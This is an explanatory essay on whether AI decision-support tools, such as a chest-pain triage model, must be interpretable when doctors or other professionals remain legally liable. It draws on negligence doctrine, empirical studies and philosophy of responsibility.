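# Whether AI advisers should have to be interpretable when a human remains legally responsible

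## The question, its terms and the main argument

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from its inputs to its output. It became a legal and ethical issue as doctors, judges, lenders and other professionals began to act on the output of AI advisers, which are systems that recommend, predict or rank while a human makes the decision. Many of these advisers are opaque models, meaning that people cannot follow how they work. The human who acts on the advice is still the responsible person, whom the law can hold liable for the outcome. An interpretability requirement would let that person use an AI adviser only if they can understand the basis of its advice. In its strict form, the requirement would allow only an interpretable model, one that a person with suitable training can follow from input to output.

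### A patient with chest pain

A patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The doctor orders a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. An AI adviser combines the result with the patient's age, vital signs and medical history, rates the patient "low risk" and suggests discharge. Something in the patient's description of the pain bothers the doctor, but the adviser gives no reasons for its rating. If the patient goes home and has a heart attack that night, the family will probably sue the doctor, the hospital or both. Keeping every such patient in for observation would protect the doctor, but it would fill the beds and make the adviser useless.

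The patient is invented, but systems like this exist. *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management* (Hsieh, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes neural networks trained on visits to one hospital in Tainan, Taiwan, to sort chest-pain patients into three groups: heart attack, other urgent illness, and low risk. On 4,456 later visits to the same hospital, the system correctly classified 2,709 of the 3,237 low-risk patients, but it also put 5 of the 203 heart-attack patients in the low-risk group. A more cautious setting reduced the 5 to 3 but raised the number of low-risk patients flagged as heart attacks from 87 to 363. Hsieh and colleagues describe the system as a decision-support aid, not a stand-alone way to rule out a heart attack, so the doctor still has to catch the heart attacks it classifies as low risk.

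Emergency departments have already used an AI adviser for a related task. The American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) summarises RAPIDxAI, a trial in 12 South Australian emergency departments. Some departments received an AI adviser for patients with raised troponin, while the others gave usual care. Over six months, 26.0% of patients in the AI group died of cardiovascular causes, had a heart attack or returned to hospital unplanned with heart trouble, compared with 26.4% under usual care. The advice did lead doctors to prescribe recommended drugs more often and to order fewer invasive scans for patients whose raised troponin had another cause.

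In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 17% of responding US physicians said they use AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Respondents also ranked regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI, and clear liability frameworks ranked first on average.

### Advice, decisions and two sources of opacity

Advice goes to a person who can reject it, whereas an automated decision takes effect without review, as when a lender's system declines an application and no loan officer sees the file. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) treats informing a human decision-maker as a distinct use of models with its own requirements, and compares it to a doctoral student asking her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student cannot combine that answer with what she knows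 herself. The chest-pain doctor has the same problem when told only "low risk". In practice, advice can function much like an automated decision because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two sources of opacity. A model may be too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. The Tainan system is complicated but not secret, since its makers published the inputs, the network structure and the decision rule. Each of its three risk estimates is the average of the outputs of five neural networks, and the estimates then go through several rounds of recalibration before a rule picks the group, so no doctor could trace the calculation during a shift.

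COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, has a secret formula, but Rudin cites evidence that the formula is not very complicated. Disclosure would make COMPAS much easier to understand, but it would do little for the neural networks. Secrecy can also encourage complexity, because competitors can easily reverse-engineer a simple formula and a vendor therefore has a reason to complicate it. Commercial models need not be complicated, though. According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a comparatively simple method, and cites interpretability as a reason.

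### Interpretable models, explanations and transparency

Emergency doctors already use a scorecard, the HEART score, that is not AI but gives advice they can follow. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* recounts that Six and colleagues designed it so that doctors could remember it and work it out without a calculator. The doctor gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for History, ECG (the electrical trace of the heart), Age, Risk factors and Troponin, and adds them up. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* reports that the average risk of a serious cardiac event within six weeks is 0.9% for totals of 0 to 3, 12% for 4 to 6 and 65% for 7 to 10. The doctor can see where each point in a total came from and can dispute any of them.

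The HEART score came from expert judgement, but machine learning can produce models of the same form. In one method Rudin describes, an algorithm chooses whole-number points between −10 and 10 for each factor, balancing fit to the data against the number of factors used. Rudin adds that what makes a model interpretable varies with the field, and that short point systems make no sense for the pixels of an image.

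A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. Hsieh and colleagues used Shapley analysis, which assigns each input a share of the credit for a prediction. They describe their model's predictive power as medically interpretable, but by the definitions above, the networks remain opaque and the Shapley analysis is a post hoc explanation. The value of such an explanation depends partly on its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what actually produced the output.

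Transparency about data, testing and purpose is different because it requires no insight into the calculation. The published list of inputs for the Tainan system includes neither the ECG nor the patient's description of the pain, so a doctor who has read it knows that the worrying description played no part in the "low risk" result. The makers also report that the system suits patients who arrive at least three hours after symptoms begin, and that it performs worse in older patients and those with poor kidney function. Such findings come from validation, which tests a system's accuracy at a defined task on cases that were not used to build it. Rudin gives a parallel from the courts, where many judges may not know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime.

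Writers on the subject do not use these words consistently. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, draws roughly the distinctions above. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) uses "explainability" for whatever lets a person reconstruct why a system made a prediction, and notes that others treat "interpretability" and "transparency" as synonyms for it. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) found no agreed definition among experts, regulators and health professionals, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "ill-defined". So if a rule required "explainable" advisers without defining the term, a scorecard, a Shapley chart or a well-written data sheet might satisfy it.

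Lipton distinguishes understanding how a model works from rationalising its output afterwards with words, pictures or similar past cases. This is the most useful distinction here, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still sorts models by it. The strictest version of understanding, which Lipton calls simulatability, requires that a person could take the inputs and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". A weaker version requires only that each part of the model make sense by itself, and another that the training procedure be well understood.

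The Tainan study shows what separates the two. Its networks compute a function f of the patient's 24 inputs and turn the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

If f is a weighted sum, f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₂₄x₂₄, the model is a logistic regression. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce its output and see what each input contributed. In the neural network, f passes the inputs through several layers that mix them nonlinearly, so the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. Anyone can still follow the arithmetic, but doing so doesn't help them understand why the network rated this patient as low risk.

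Whether a model is simulatable depends on its size as well as its type. Lipton notes that a weighted sum with very many terms, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also observes that people are not simulatable. If the chest-pain doctor phones a cardiologist, the cardiologist gives a post hoc account of a judgement whose workings nobody can inspect. Lipton considers such accounts informative, but he warns that a method tuned to satisfy its audience may produce plausible but misleading explanations.

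### Negligence, the standard of care and product liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care the law requires. The injured person must normally show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the harm. A bad outcome alone does not prove negligence, so a doctor who mistakenly discharges one of the five misclassified heart-attack patients is negligent only if the mistake was careless.

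Courts judge carelessness against the standard of care, which is the level of care the law expects from a reasonable member of the profession. They usually rely on evidence from other practitioners about what a competent doctor would have done with the same patient and information. The standard can therefore change as practice changes, and a doctor could in principle fall below it either by following an AI adviser or by ignoring one.

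Product liability falls on the maker or seller of a defective product that causes harm. In many cases the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. The defect may be in the design or in missing warnings, for example if a vendor failed to mention that a chest-pain system performs badly in patients with kidney disease. A claim against the maker does not by itself release the doctor from liability, and one injury can lead to claims against both.

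### The argument for a requirement

The argument from responsibility to an interpretability requirement has five premises:

1. A person may fairly be held liable for a decision only if that person had a fair chance to get it right.
2. For someone acting on AI advice, a fair chance means being able to tell when the advice is wrong.
3. Telling when the advice is wrong needs access to the basis of the advice.
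4. Interpretability gives the responsible person access that he or she can actually use.
5. The gain outweighs any loss of accuracy, and no cheaper means would achieve it.

If all five premises hold, a hospital should not give the chest-pain doctor an AI adviser unless the doctor can understand the basis of its advice. The strict form of the requirement needs a stronger premise 4, that only an interpretable model, not a post hoc explanation, gives usable access. Rudin takes that position for high-stakes decisions. Amann and colleagues accept explanations of opaque models, and would accept performance alone only where no explanation is possible.

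Premise 1 is a claim about fairness, and experiments cannot settle it. Moral philosophy about control, knowledge and blame bears on it, as does the law, which in some fields holds people liable even when they took every reasonable care.

Premise 2 ties a fair chance to the individual case. One could instead say that doctors have a fair chance if they can judge beforehand whether the adviser is reliable enough to follow. How courts and professions treat other instruments provides evidence on this. Amann and colleagues observe that doctors know in general how a laboratory test works but cannot explain any single result, and medicine relies on such tests every day.

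Evidence on how professionals catch errors bears on premise 3. Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin*, studied 33,392 patients whom the HEART score rated low risk. Doctors admitted 6.3% of them anyway, and 1.90% of those admitted died, had a heart attack or needed a procedure to reopen or bypass a heart artery within 30 days, against 0.26% of those sent home. The doctors' doubts were evidently informative, although 80 of the 120 patients with such events had been sent home, and admission itself may lead to more procedures. The study did not compare the score with an opaque adviser, so it does not show whether seeing the parts of the score helped.

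In a trial described in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, 50 physicians made more accurate decisions on standard chest-pain cases after reading recommendations from GPT-4, a language model whose workings nobody can trace. This suggests that people may be able to use advice well without knowing how it was produced. But premise 3 is about spotting wrong recommendations, and physicians could make better decisions overall without getting better at that.

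Experiments can test premise 4, the claim that interpretability gives usable access. In the most direct kind, researchers give some participants only the output and others an interpretable model or an explanation, make some of the advice wrong, and count how often each group rejects the wrong advice. Where access comes through a post hoc explanation, the explanation's fidelity to the model also needs testing. Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help clinicians check whether the system used factors that make clinical sense. They expect this to work mainly for systematic errors, such as those in patients unlike the training data, and much less for random ones. Their paper is a conceptual analysis, and they did not test clinicians.

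Premise 5 needs comparisons of interpretable and opaque models on the same task. Hsieh and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the same data as their networks. The regressions failed to flag 39 of the 203 heart-attack patients, while the networks missed 12. The gap was much smaller on the error that matters most in the chest-pain case, placing a heart-attack patient in the low-risk group, which the regressions did 7 times and the networks 5. The networks also correctly identified more low-risk patients, 2,709 against 2,175. How much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model therefore depends heavily on which errors one counts.

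Other comparisons are less direct. *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that a deep-learning model caught 62% of heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, while the standard ECG criteria caught 27% at the same false-alarm rate. Those criteria are a fixed clinical rule, and a newly trained interpretable model might have done better.

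Rudin denies that accuracy and interpretability generally conflict, whereas Amann and colleagues think they conflict in many uses. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025) ask in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* whether explainability is worth pursuing at all, and the philosopher Alex John London argues against requiring it where validation shows that a system is accurate. The clause about less burdensome means depends on different evidence, about how much protection the doctor and the patient would get from validation, from the disclosures that American and European rules already partly require, or from shifting liability to hospitals and makers.

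## What liability law expects of people who rely on AI advice

Suppose the chest-pain doctor accepts the "low risk" rating, and the patient goes home, has a heart attack and sues. To win a negligence claim, the patient has to prove duty, breach and causation. Very few cases about AI advice have reached the courts, so lawyers mostly reason from older cases about medical practice, new technology and missing records.

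The most detailed guidance for England and Wales is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published in July 2026 after a public consultation. Practising lawyers drafted it with advice from a wider group of experts. It does not bind courts, but English judges directly adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*. The taskforce concluded that existing law can resolve most disputes about harm from AI. It defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", which according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* was meant to cover systems with opaque reasoning and outputs that the user can neither predict nor fully control.

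### Duty and breach

A doctor owes the patient a duty of care with or without an AI adviser. Selbst (2020) points out in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that AI advisers mostly enter settings where such duties already exist, so they mainly affect the question of breach.

Opacity can, however, bring other defendants into the case. *You could be liable for not using AI*, by the barrister Mandagere (2026), recounts the taskforce's example of software that reads scans. The software's developer may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, that they would cause harm and that radiologists would find them hard to detect. On this reasoning, the case that the developer owes a duty of its own gets stronger as the errors get harder for a doctor to catch.

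Hospitals have less room to shift the blame. A National Health Service (NHS) trust has a non-delegable duty to its patients, so it remains responsible for their care even when it hands part of the work to someone else. The trust therefore can't defeat a claim by arguing that the AI tool it bought was defective. It may be able to recover the money from the developer afterwards, so Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recommends strong indemnities in purchase contracts.

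Breach is harder. Under the test that English courts take from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts is not negligent (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). The patient in *Bolam* was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about those precautions, and the court found no negligence. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* (1997) that the medical opinion must have a logical basis. For the chest-pain doctor, the question is whether a responsible body of emergency doctors would have discharged this patient on the same information, including the AI rating and the worrying description of the pain.

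According to Clyde & Co, the taskforce considers that professionals who do not understand an AI tool well enough will find it harder to argue that they used reasonable care and skill. Professionals who fail to oversee the tool's outputs also risk being found negligent.

Mandagere lists what the taskforce expects of lawyers, including checking an AI system before using it for a client, testing whether it suits the task, reviewing its output and being able to explain how its use will benefit the client. A lawyer could do all of this without being able to trace any of the system's calculations. By the same standard, a doctor could probably understand the Tainan networks sufficiently by knowing which inputs they use, how often they miss heart attacks and in which patients they perform worse. This duty to know one's tools is weaker than an interpretability requirement, and much weaker than its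 strict form.

Opaque AI advice makes a decision harder to document. Clyde & Co advise doctors who consult a chatbot to record why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. A doctor who sees only a "low risk" rating can record that it matched their own assessment, but not that the reasons behind it were sound.

Oversight also takes time, which the responsible person may not have. Guidance for judges in England and Wales requires them to check the accuracy of anything an AI tool gives them. But in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2026), who is head of civil justice there, expects AI to give judges assistance much faster than they can check it, and thinks a judge with 1,000 machine recommendations to review will end up approving them. Judges don't normally face negligence claims over their rulings, so the usual remedy for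 a bad one is an appeal. Selbst notes that tort law, which includes negligence, does not regulate lending either. Negligence therefore applies far more directly to medicine than to sentencing or credit.

### Causation and harm

Even if the doctor was careless, the patient must show that reasonable care would probably have led to a better outcome. If a careful doctor would also have sent the patient home, the claim fails. Clyde & Co warn that the link between carelessness and harm can be hard to prove when nobody can reconstruct what the AI tool would have produced if the doctor had used it properly.

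Some of this difficulty comes from missing records. Mandagere says the taskforce looked to *Keefe*, a 2010 case in which an employer had failed to take required noise measurements. The court judged the worker's evidence generously and the employer's critically, because the employer's breach had made the claim hard to prove. A court might do the same if a developer did not log the inputs to an AI system, or a doctor did not record why they considered an output reliable, when they should have.

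Berz accepts this but shows its limits with *Shawe-Lincoln*, a 2012 case in which a defendant did not produce a call log. The court refused to hold that against the defendant, who had no duty to keep the log. The burden of proof also stays with the patient. In Berz's view, a party that uses a black box "may not be permitted to hide inside it", but whether it can do so depends largely on whether it had a duty to keep the missing information.

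The difficulty can also come from the model itself, in which case the taskforce suggests that experts may be able to fill gaps by experiment. If the hospital had kept the exact version of the Tainan system and the patient's 24 inputs, an expert could rerun the system, confirm the "low risk" result and see which changes to the inputs would have altered it, without following the networks' calculation. Good records of an opaque model might therefore help the patient prove causation more than an interpretable model with no records would.

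When experiments can't establish causation, courts sometimes relax the usual test. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords allowed claims from people with an asbestos-related cancer who could show only that the defendant's breach had materially increased their risk. According to Mandagere, the taskforce thinks a court might take a similar approach to causation in AI cases because of AI's black-box nature. Berz is more cautious, because the Supreme Court has since described *Fairchild* as a narrow exception. She thinks any broad change would probably need legislation.

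Harm is easy to establish in the chest-pain case. Selbst observes that a wrong diagnosis usually becomes apparent eventually, but often only through the injury it causes, when it is too late for the doctor to act. Errors in a personalised treatment recommendation are harder to detect. If the patient does badly, nobody can rerun the illness with a different treatment, so the patient may never find out whether the advice was wrong.

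### Who is exposed when the advice is followed or rejected

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines when a doctor is liable under American law for following or rejecting AI advice. The result depends on whether the advice is right and whether it matches the standard of care. The table assumes that the wrong decision injures the patient.

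| AI advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care, and right | No injury | Injury, doctor exposed to liability |
| Usual care, but wrong | Injury, but no liability | No injury |
| Departs from usual care, and right | No injury | Injury, but no liability |
| Departs from usual care, and wrong | Injury, doctor exposed to liability | No injury |

The doctor is exposed to liability in only two of the eight combinations, both of which involve departing from usual care. Suppose the chest-pain patient has a low HEART score. Doctors send most such patients home, so a doctor who follows an AI adviser's suggestion to discharge is giving usual care. If the patient then has a heart attack, the doctor has a good defence, unless the description of the pain called for more tests. If the score is instead 5, doctors would normally keep the patient for observation. A doctor who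 discharges this patient on the AI's advice will be exposed to liability if the advice is wrong.

Doctors can therefore protect themselves by giving usual care whatever the AI adviser recommends. According to Radiology Business' *How radiologists can avoid malpractice lawsuits when using AI*, Price and colleagues conclude that the safest use of AI is to confirm current practice, and that this may limit its potential. AI advice can't help prevent a heart attack or free a hospital bed if it never changes a decision.

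The table does not include whether the doctor understood the advice. Doctors can usually tell whether a recommendation matches usual care, but often can't tell whether it is right. An interpretable model would help them only if it made it easier to judge whether the advice is right. They have little legal reason to want one when the advice confirms what they would have done anyway, but much more when it departs from usual care and they have to defend following it.

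Real cases will be less clear-cut, because *Bolam* allows for several acceptable practices at once and usual care changes. HealthExec reports that Price and colleagues think courts will probably accept reliance on AI as a defence for departing from usual care well before they hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice.

### Errors that a careful user cannot detect

A finding of negligence assumes that the defendant could have avoided the harm by taking more care. Selbst argues that AI advisers undermine this assumption because many of them are meant to find patterns that people can't. A self-driving car's vision system, by contrast, copies a human ability, so anyone can see when it has failed to recognise a bus. If an AI adviser diagnoses a rare disease that the doctor had not considered, the doctor will believe it or not "almost as an article of faith", in Selbst's words, because there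 is no principled way to decide.

Selbst argues that an AI adviser may reduce errors overall, which makes it reasonable to use, but that users can't detect the errors that remain. A court can't call users careless for missing undetectable errors, because that would turn negligence into strict liability, which is liability without fault. It must therefore hold users liable for all such errors or for none, and Selbst expects courts to choose none. Fewer patients may be injured than before, but those who are will regularly lose their claims.

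This point is narrower than the common complaint that AI is unforeseeable. Everyone can foresee that a diagnostic tool will sometimes misdiagnose, and Selbst agrees that the harm is foreseeable in the usual legal sense. But the doctor can't foresee which patient's result will be wrong. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a later article about autonomous AI agents, argues that developers should not escape liability just because the path from their system to the injury was novel or obscure. That would help patients sue developers, but doctors would be no better at spotting wrong results.

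Selbst thinks interpretability can help with some errors. He describes a model, built by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. Because the model was interpretable, its makers could see that it treated asthma as lowering the risk. The pattern was real in the hospital's data, probably because patients with asthma noticed their symptoms earlier and received emergency treatment, but it made no medical sense to consider them safe for that reason. A doctor who could see how the model treated asthma and still followed it might well be negligent.

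Selbst argues that if the model had instead linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors would not have known whether the link was an error or a discovery. Seeing how a model works exposes an error only when the error conflicts with something the doctor already knows. He also notes that staff at Duke's hospitals developed new expertise about a sepsis-detection system by using it over time, and that such experience could eventually become part of the standard of care.

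Selbst nevertheless concludes that negligence law may fail to adapt unless legislation at least requires AI to be interpretable and transparent. This is one of the strongest legal arguments for such a requirement, but his main concern is compensating injured people. Interpretability could increase a doctor's liability, because a careful doctor would be expected to catch some errors that were previously undetectable.

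The chest-pain case also shows that a doctor can sometimes doubt the advice without understanding the model. The Tainan networks never received the worrying description of the pain, and that omission is a good reason to investigate further, however they used the other information. Selbst's argument is much stronger where the adviser has all the information the doctor has.

Busy users can miss even detectable errors. Selbst cites work by Greenberg and Ridgely on software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. The software often produces so many warnings that doctors start to ignore them, but it logs each ignored warning, which could help a patient who later sues. Courts could require doctors to be unusually vigilant, or they could accept that an average doctor can't stay that vigilant. Selbst thinks either approach is defensible, but he expects the first to discourage use of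 the technology and the second to leave more injuries uncompensated.

If the doctor was not careless, the patient may sue the AI's maker instead. The outcome of such a claim is uncertain in England because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly treat standalone software as a product. Clyde & Co think the Act might cover radiology equipment with built-in AI but probably not a chatbot. The Law Commission is reviewing the definition of a product, and the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive already includes software. The patient could also sue the NHS trust, but the trust's non-delegable duty would normally be to see that reasonable care is taken, so the patient would still have to show that someone was careless.

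### When the law may demand an opaque model

A doctor could be negligent for not using AI, as well as for relying on it too much. Hacker, Krestel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explainable AI under Contract and Tort Law* that accuracy and explainability both matter to reasonable care. An explanation may help a doctor recognise a false result, which favours an explainable model. But if an opaque model is accurate enough to prevent more harm than an explainable one, tort law may require the opaque one. The legal scholars Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, quoted by Berz, predict that malpractice law will require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis once they are demonstrably better than human diagnosticians.

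The Tainan study shows how the duty to take reasonable care could conflict with an interpretability requirement, because its neural networks missed fewer heart attacks than its logistic regressions. If a hospital chose the regressions because doctors could follow them, a patient whose heart attack they missed but the networks would have flagged could argue that the choice was unreasonable. The hospital could reply that the two methods differed much less on the most dangerous error, which is putting a heart-attack patient in the low-risk group. A court would have to decide which errors matter before deciding which model reasonable care required.

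The UK taskforce accepts that failing to use AI can be a breach of duty, and gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is effective at finding cancerous tumours. Clyde & Co connect this to *Bolitho*, since the radiologist is most vulnerable if the decision not to use the system has no logical defence. A solicitor could also be in breach for failing to advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a very large number of documents. Mandagere quotes the taskforce's view that the question is "no different from that which arises in respect of any other tool".

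There is some precedent for this. Berz cites *Marriott*, a 1999 case about a doctor who did not refer a patient for further investigation. The risk was small but the possible harm was serious, and the court treated the failure to refer as logically indefensible.

The radiologist could therefore be negligent for not using an effective tumour detector, or for using it without understanding it well enough. If the only effective detector is opaque, the radiologist can meet both demands only if understanding it well enough does not require following its calculation. So the taskforce's position seems hard to reconcile with a strict interpretability requirement. A legislature could still impose one, and a radiologist could then hardly be negligent for obeying it, but patients would lose any benefit the opaque detector offered.

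### Two stages of transparency

Berz argues that better average accuracy is not enough to create a duty to use AI, because an average does not determine what is best for a particular patient. She adds that a system that improves results overall may do worse for patients who are rare in its training data, and that a system that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor in question.

Her last reason is the weakest. She explains earlier in the article that the standard of care is objective, so courts do not usually adjust it to each defendant's ability. A doctor with less than average skill can't plead this as a defence, so it is unclear why the law should compare an AI system with that doctor instead of with a reasonably competent one. An exceptionally good doctor has a better argument, because better judgement is a sound reason to reject the advice.

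Berz proposes that the law consider transparency at two stages. *Pre-deployment transparency* concerns what doctors can know before they start using a system, such as its intended scope, where its data came from and how well it performs. Once a system has this kind of transparency, regulatory approval and an endorsement from a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), Berz would expect doctors to use it by default and to explain why if they did not. A doctor could justify not using it because the patient fell outside its scope or refused its use, but not because of general unease.

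*Post-deployment interpretability* concerns the individual result. Berz argues that the law cannot expect a doctor to follow a recommendation unless the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the system made it. Besides a score such as "malignancy risk: 0.72", the screen might show which features of the patient raised the estimate, how uncertain it is and whether the patient differs from those in the training data. She does not require the model itself to be interpretable and would accept post hoc explanations, including Shapley values and saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result).

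In the chest-pain case, the doctor could not be negligent merely for rejecting an unexplained "low risk" rating, but could be negligent for accepting it. Berz thinks that when the consequences are grave, the lack of a discernible reason may itself create a duty to investigate further. But if conventional tests independently confirm the result, relying on it is not careless just because nobody can explain it. Berz therefore holds that doctors have to follow advice only if it is interpretable, though they may sometimes rely on advice that is not.

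This approach is more flexible than an interpretability requirement and gives the doctor considerable protection. But the second stage depends heavily on post hoc explanations being faithful to the model and useful to doctors. Berz acknowledges that explanations and confidence scores can overwhelm people. If an explanation looks convincing but does not reflect what produced the result, her framework could oblige a doctor to follow bad advice.

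If a doctor still disagrees with the system, Berz writes, a second doctor could review the case, which would take time and staff, or the first could discuss the disagreement with the patient. She doubts that patients can fairly be asked to choose between the doctor's judgment and the system's output when they can't judge how reliable either is. For emergencies and cancer care, she suggests automatically referring cases to a human reviewer when the system has low confidence or the risk is high.

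### How jurors judge a doctor who had AI advice

In many American malpractice cases, a jury decides whether the doctor was negligent, so ordinary people's views matter as well as legal doctrine. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They assigned each participant to one of five conditions. In one, the radiologist had no AI. In the other four, the AI had either caught the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either were or were not told the AI's error rates.

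Participants were more likely to side against the radiologist when the AI had caught the abnormality the radiologist missed than when the AI had missed it too. Telling them the error rates tended to make them more lenient. They apparently treated the AI's result as evidence of what a careful radiologist should have seen. The table above therefore leaves out the risk that a doctor who rejects correct AI advice may look careless to a jury, even if the law does not yet treat the advice as part of usual care.

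The effect of error rates makes sense. Berz gives an example from breast screening, in which 1% of women have cancer, the test detects 90% of cancers, and it wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and the test flags 9 of them. It also flags about 89 of the 990 healthy women. The chance that a flagged woman has cancer is therefore

9 / (9 + 89) ≈ 9%.

With these figures, about ten of every eleven tumours the AI flags are false alarms, so dismissing a flag after a careful look may be reasonable. A juror who hears only that the AI flagged a tumour and the radiologist dismissed it may think the radiologist ignored strong evidence. Jurors can learn the false-alarm rate from validation data without knowing how the AI works.

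In a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, published in 2026, about 75% judged that the radiologist had breached the duty of care after reading the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. A hospital could adopt double reading with either an opaque or an interpretable model, but the second reading takes time that the AI may have been meant to save.

Participants in these experiments read a short description without hearing opposing experts or deliberating as a jury, and in England a judge would normally decide the case alone. The descriptions varied error rates and working methods but not explanations. An explanation might help a radiologist in court by showing that the AI had reacted to something irrelevant, or it might make the radiologist look worse if it had pointed to the exact location of the tumour. Researchers could test this by showing some mock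 jurors the explanation the radiologist saw and varying whether it was accurate.

In interviews that Mansi and Riedl published in 2025, physicians' legal worries shaped what they wanted AI systems to explain. Physicians may therefore want explanations partly so that they can defend their decisions later. A written reason that fits usual practice could serve that purpose well even if it didn't help the physician notice that the advice was wrong.

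## Whether it is fair to hold people responsible for advice they cannot check

In principle, a doctor is not liable in negligence for harm that they could not have avoided by taking more care. Philosophers usually set two more general conditions for blaming someone fairly. The control condition requires that the outcome trace back to something the person did. The knowledge (or epistemic) condition requires that the person knew, or was in a position to know, what they were doing, what would probably follow and why it mattered morally. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who turns on a light and, through circumstances nobody could foresee, electrocutes a neighbour. That person controlled the switch but could not have known what it would do, so they are not to blame for the harm.

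### Control and knowledge when acting on advice

The chest-pain doctor can reject the "low risk" rating and keep the patient in, but this formal power can be of little use without enough time to exercise it. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, point to Tesla collisions in which Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to take over safely. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that buys an accurate AI adviser, reduces its doctors to checking the output, and gives them more patients because checking is quick. Most of these doctors would probably end up accepting whatever the system suggested because they lacked the time to question it, and an interpretable model would not give them more time.

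The knowledge condition is harder to apply because the same action can be described in many ways. The doctor knows that they are discharging a patient whom the system rated low risk, but not that they are sending home a patient who is about to have a heart attack. According to Baum and colleagues, a person can be responsible for an action under one description and not under another.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. Mishra explains in the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine* that most philosophers blame people for what they do in ignorance only if they are also to blame for the ignorance. Doctors have an excuse for not treating a disease if nobody has found a cure, but not if they didn't pay attention when the cure came up in medical school. Similarly, a doctor who never learned that the Tainan system performs worse in patients with poor kidney function has a weak excuse if it fails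 in such a patient. The excuse is much better for a doctor who knew everything that testing had revealed and still discharged one of the five misclassified heart-attack patients.

Mishra adds that ignorance is less blameworthy when it is hard to correct. Doctors have little training in deciding how much weight to give a machine's opinion, which is partly a question for epistemologists. Once a hospital has taught its doctors how to weigh the advice, they lose much of that excuse.

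These two conditions support premise 1 (that liability is fair only if the person had a fair chance to get the decision right) as it applies to blame. They support it less well for liability in general. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without having done anything wrong, and many people accept this because it ensures that someone can pay the victim. Premise 1 is therefore most plausible where liability includes a finding of fault, as it does in most claims against doctors. Lawton and colleagues point out that even when the hospital pays as the employer, the patient first has to show that the doctor was at fault.

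### Why the responsible person may need reasons

Baum and colleagues begin by asking why anyone should want a responsible person. They imagine April, a Black woman who applies for a management post, and a fully automated hiring system that ranks her last because of her race and gender. April has suffered discrimination, but she may have nobody she can fairly blame, which is called a responsibility gap. The developers and the company may have been unable to foresee this result, and so many people may have contributed to it that none is clearly at fault. Baum and colleagues consider such gaps undesirable because people who expect blame for bad decisions have an incentive to decide carefully, and because April should be able to demand that someone admit the wrong and make amends.

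Giving the final decision to Herbert, the human resources manager, may not close the gap. Suppose he rejects April on the system's recommendation, reasonably believing that the system is unbiased because an independent body has accredited it. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. If an explanation showed that April's college, hobbies and postcode had counted heavily against her, Herbert might notice that the college is historically Black and start to doubt the ranking.

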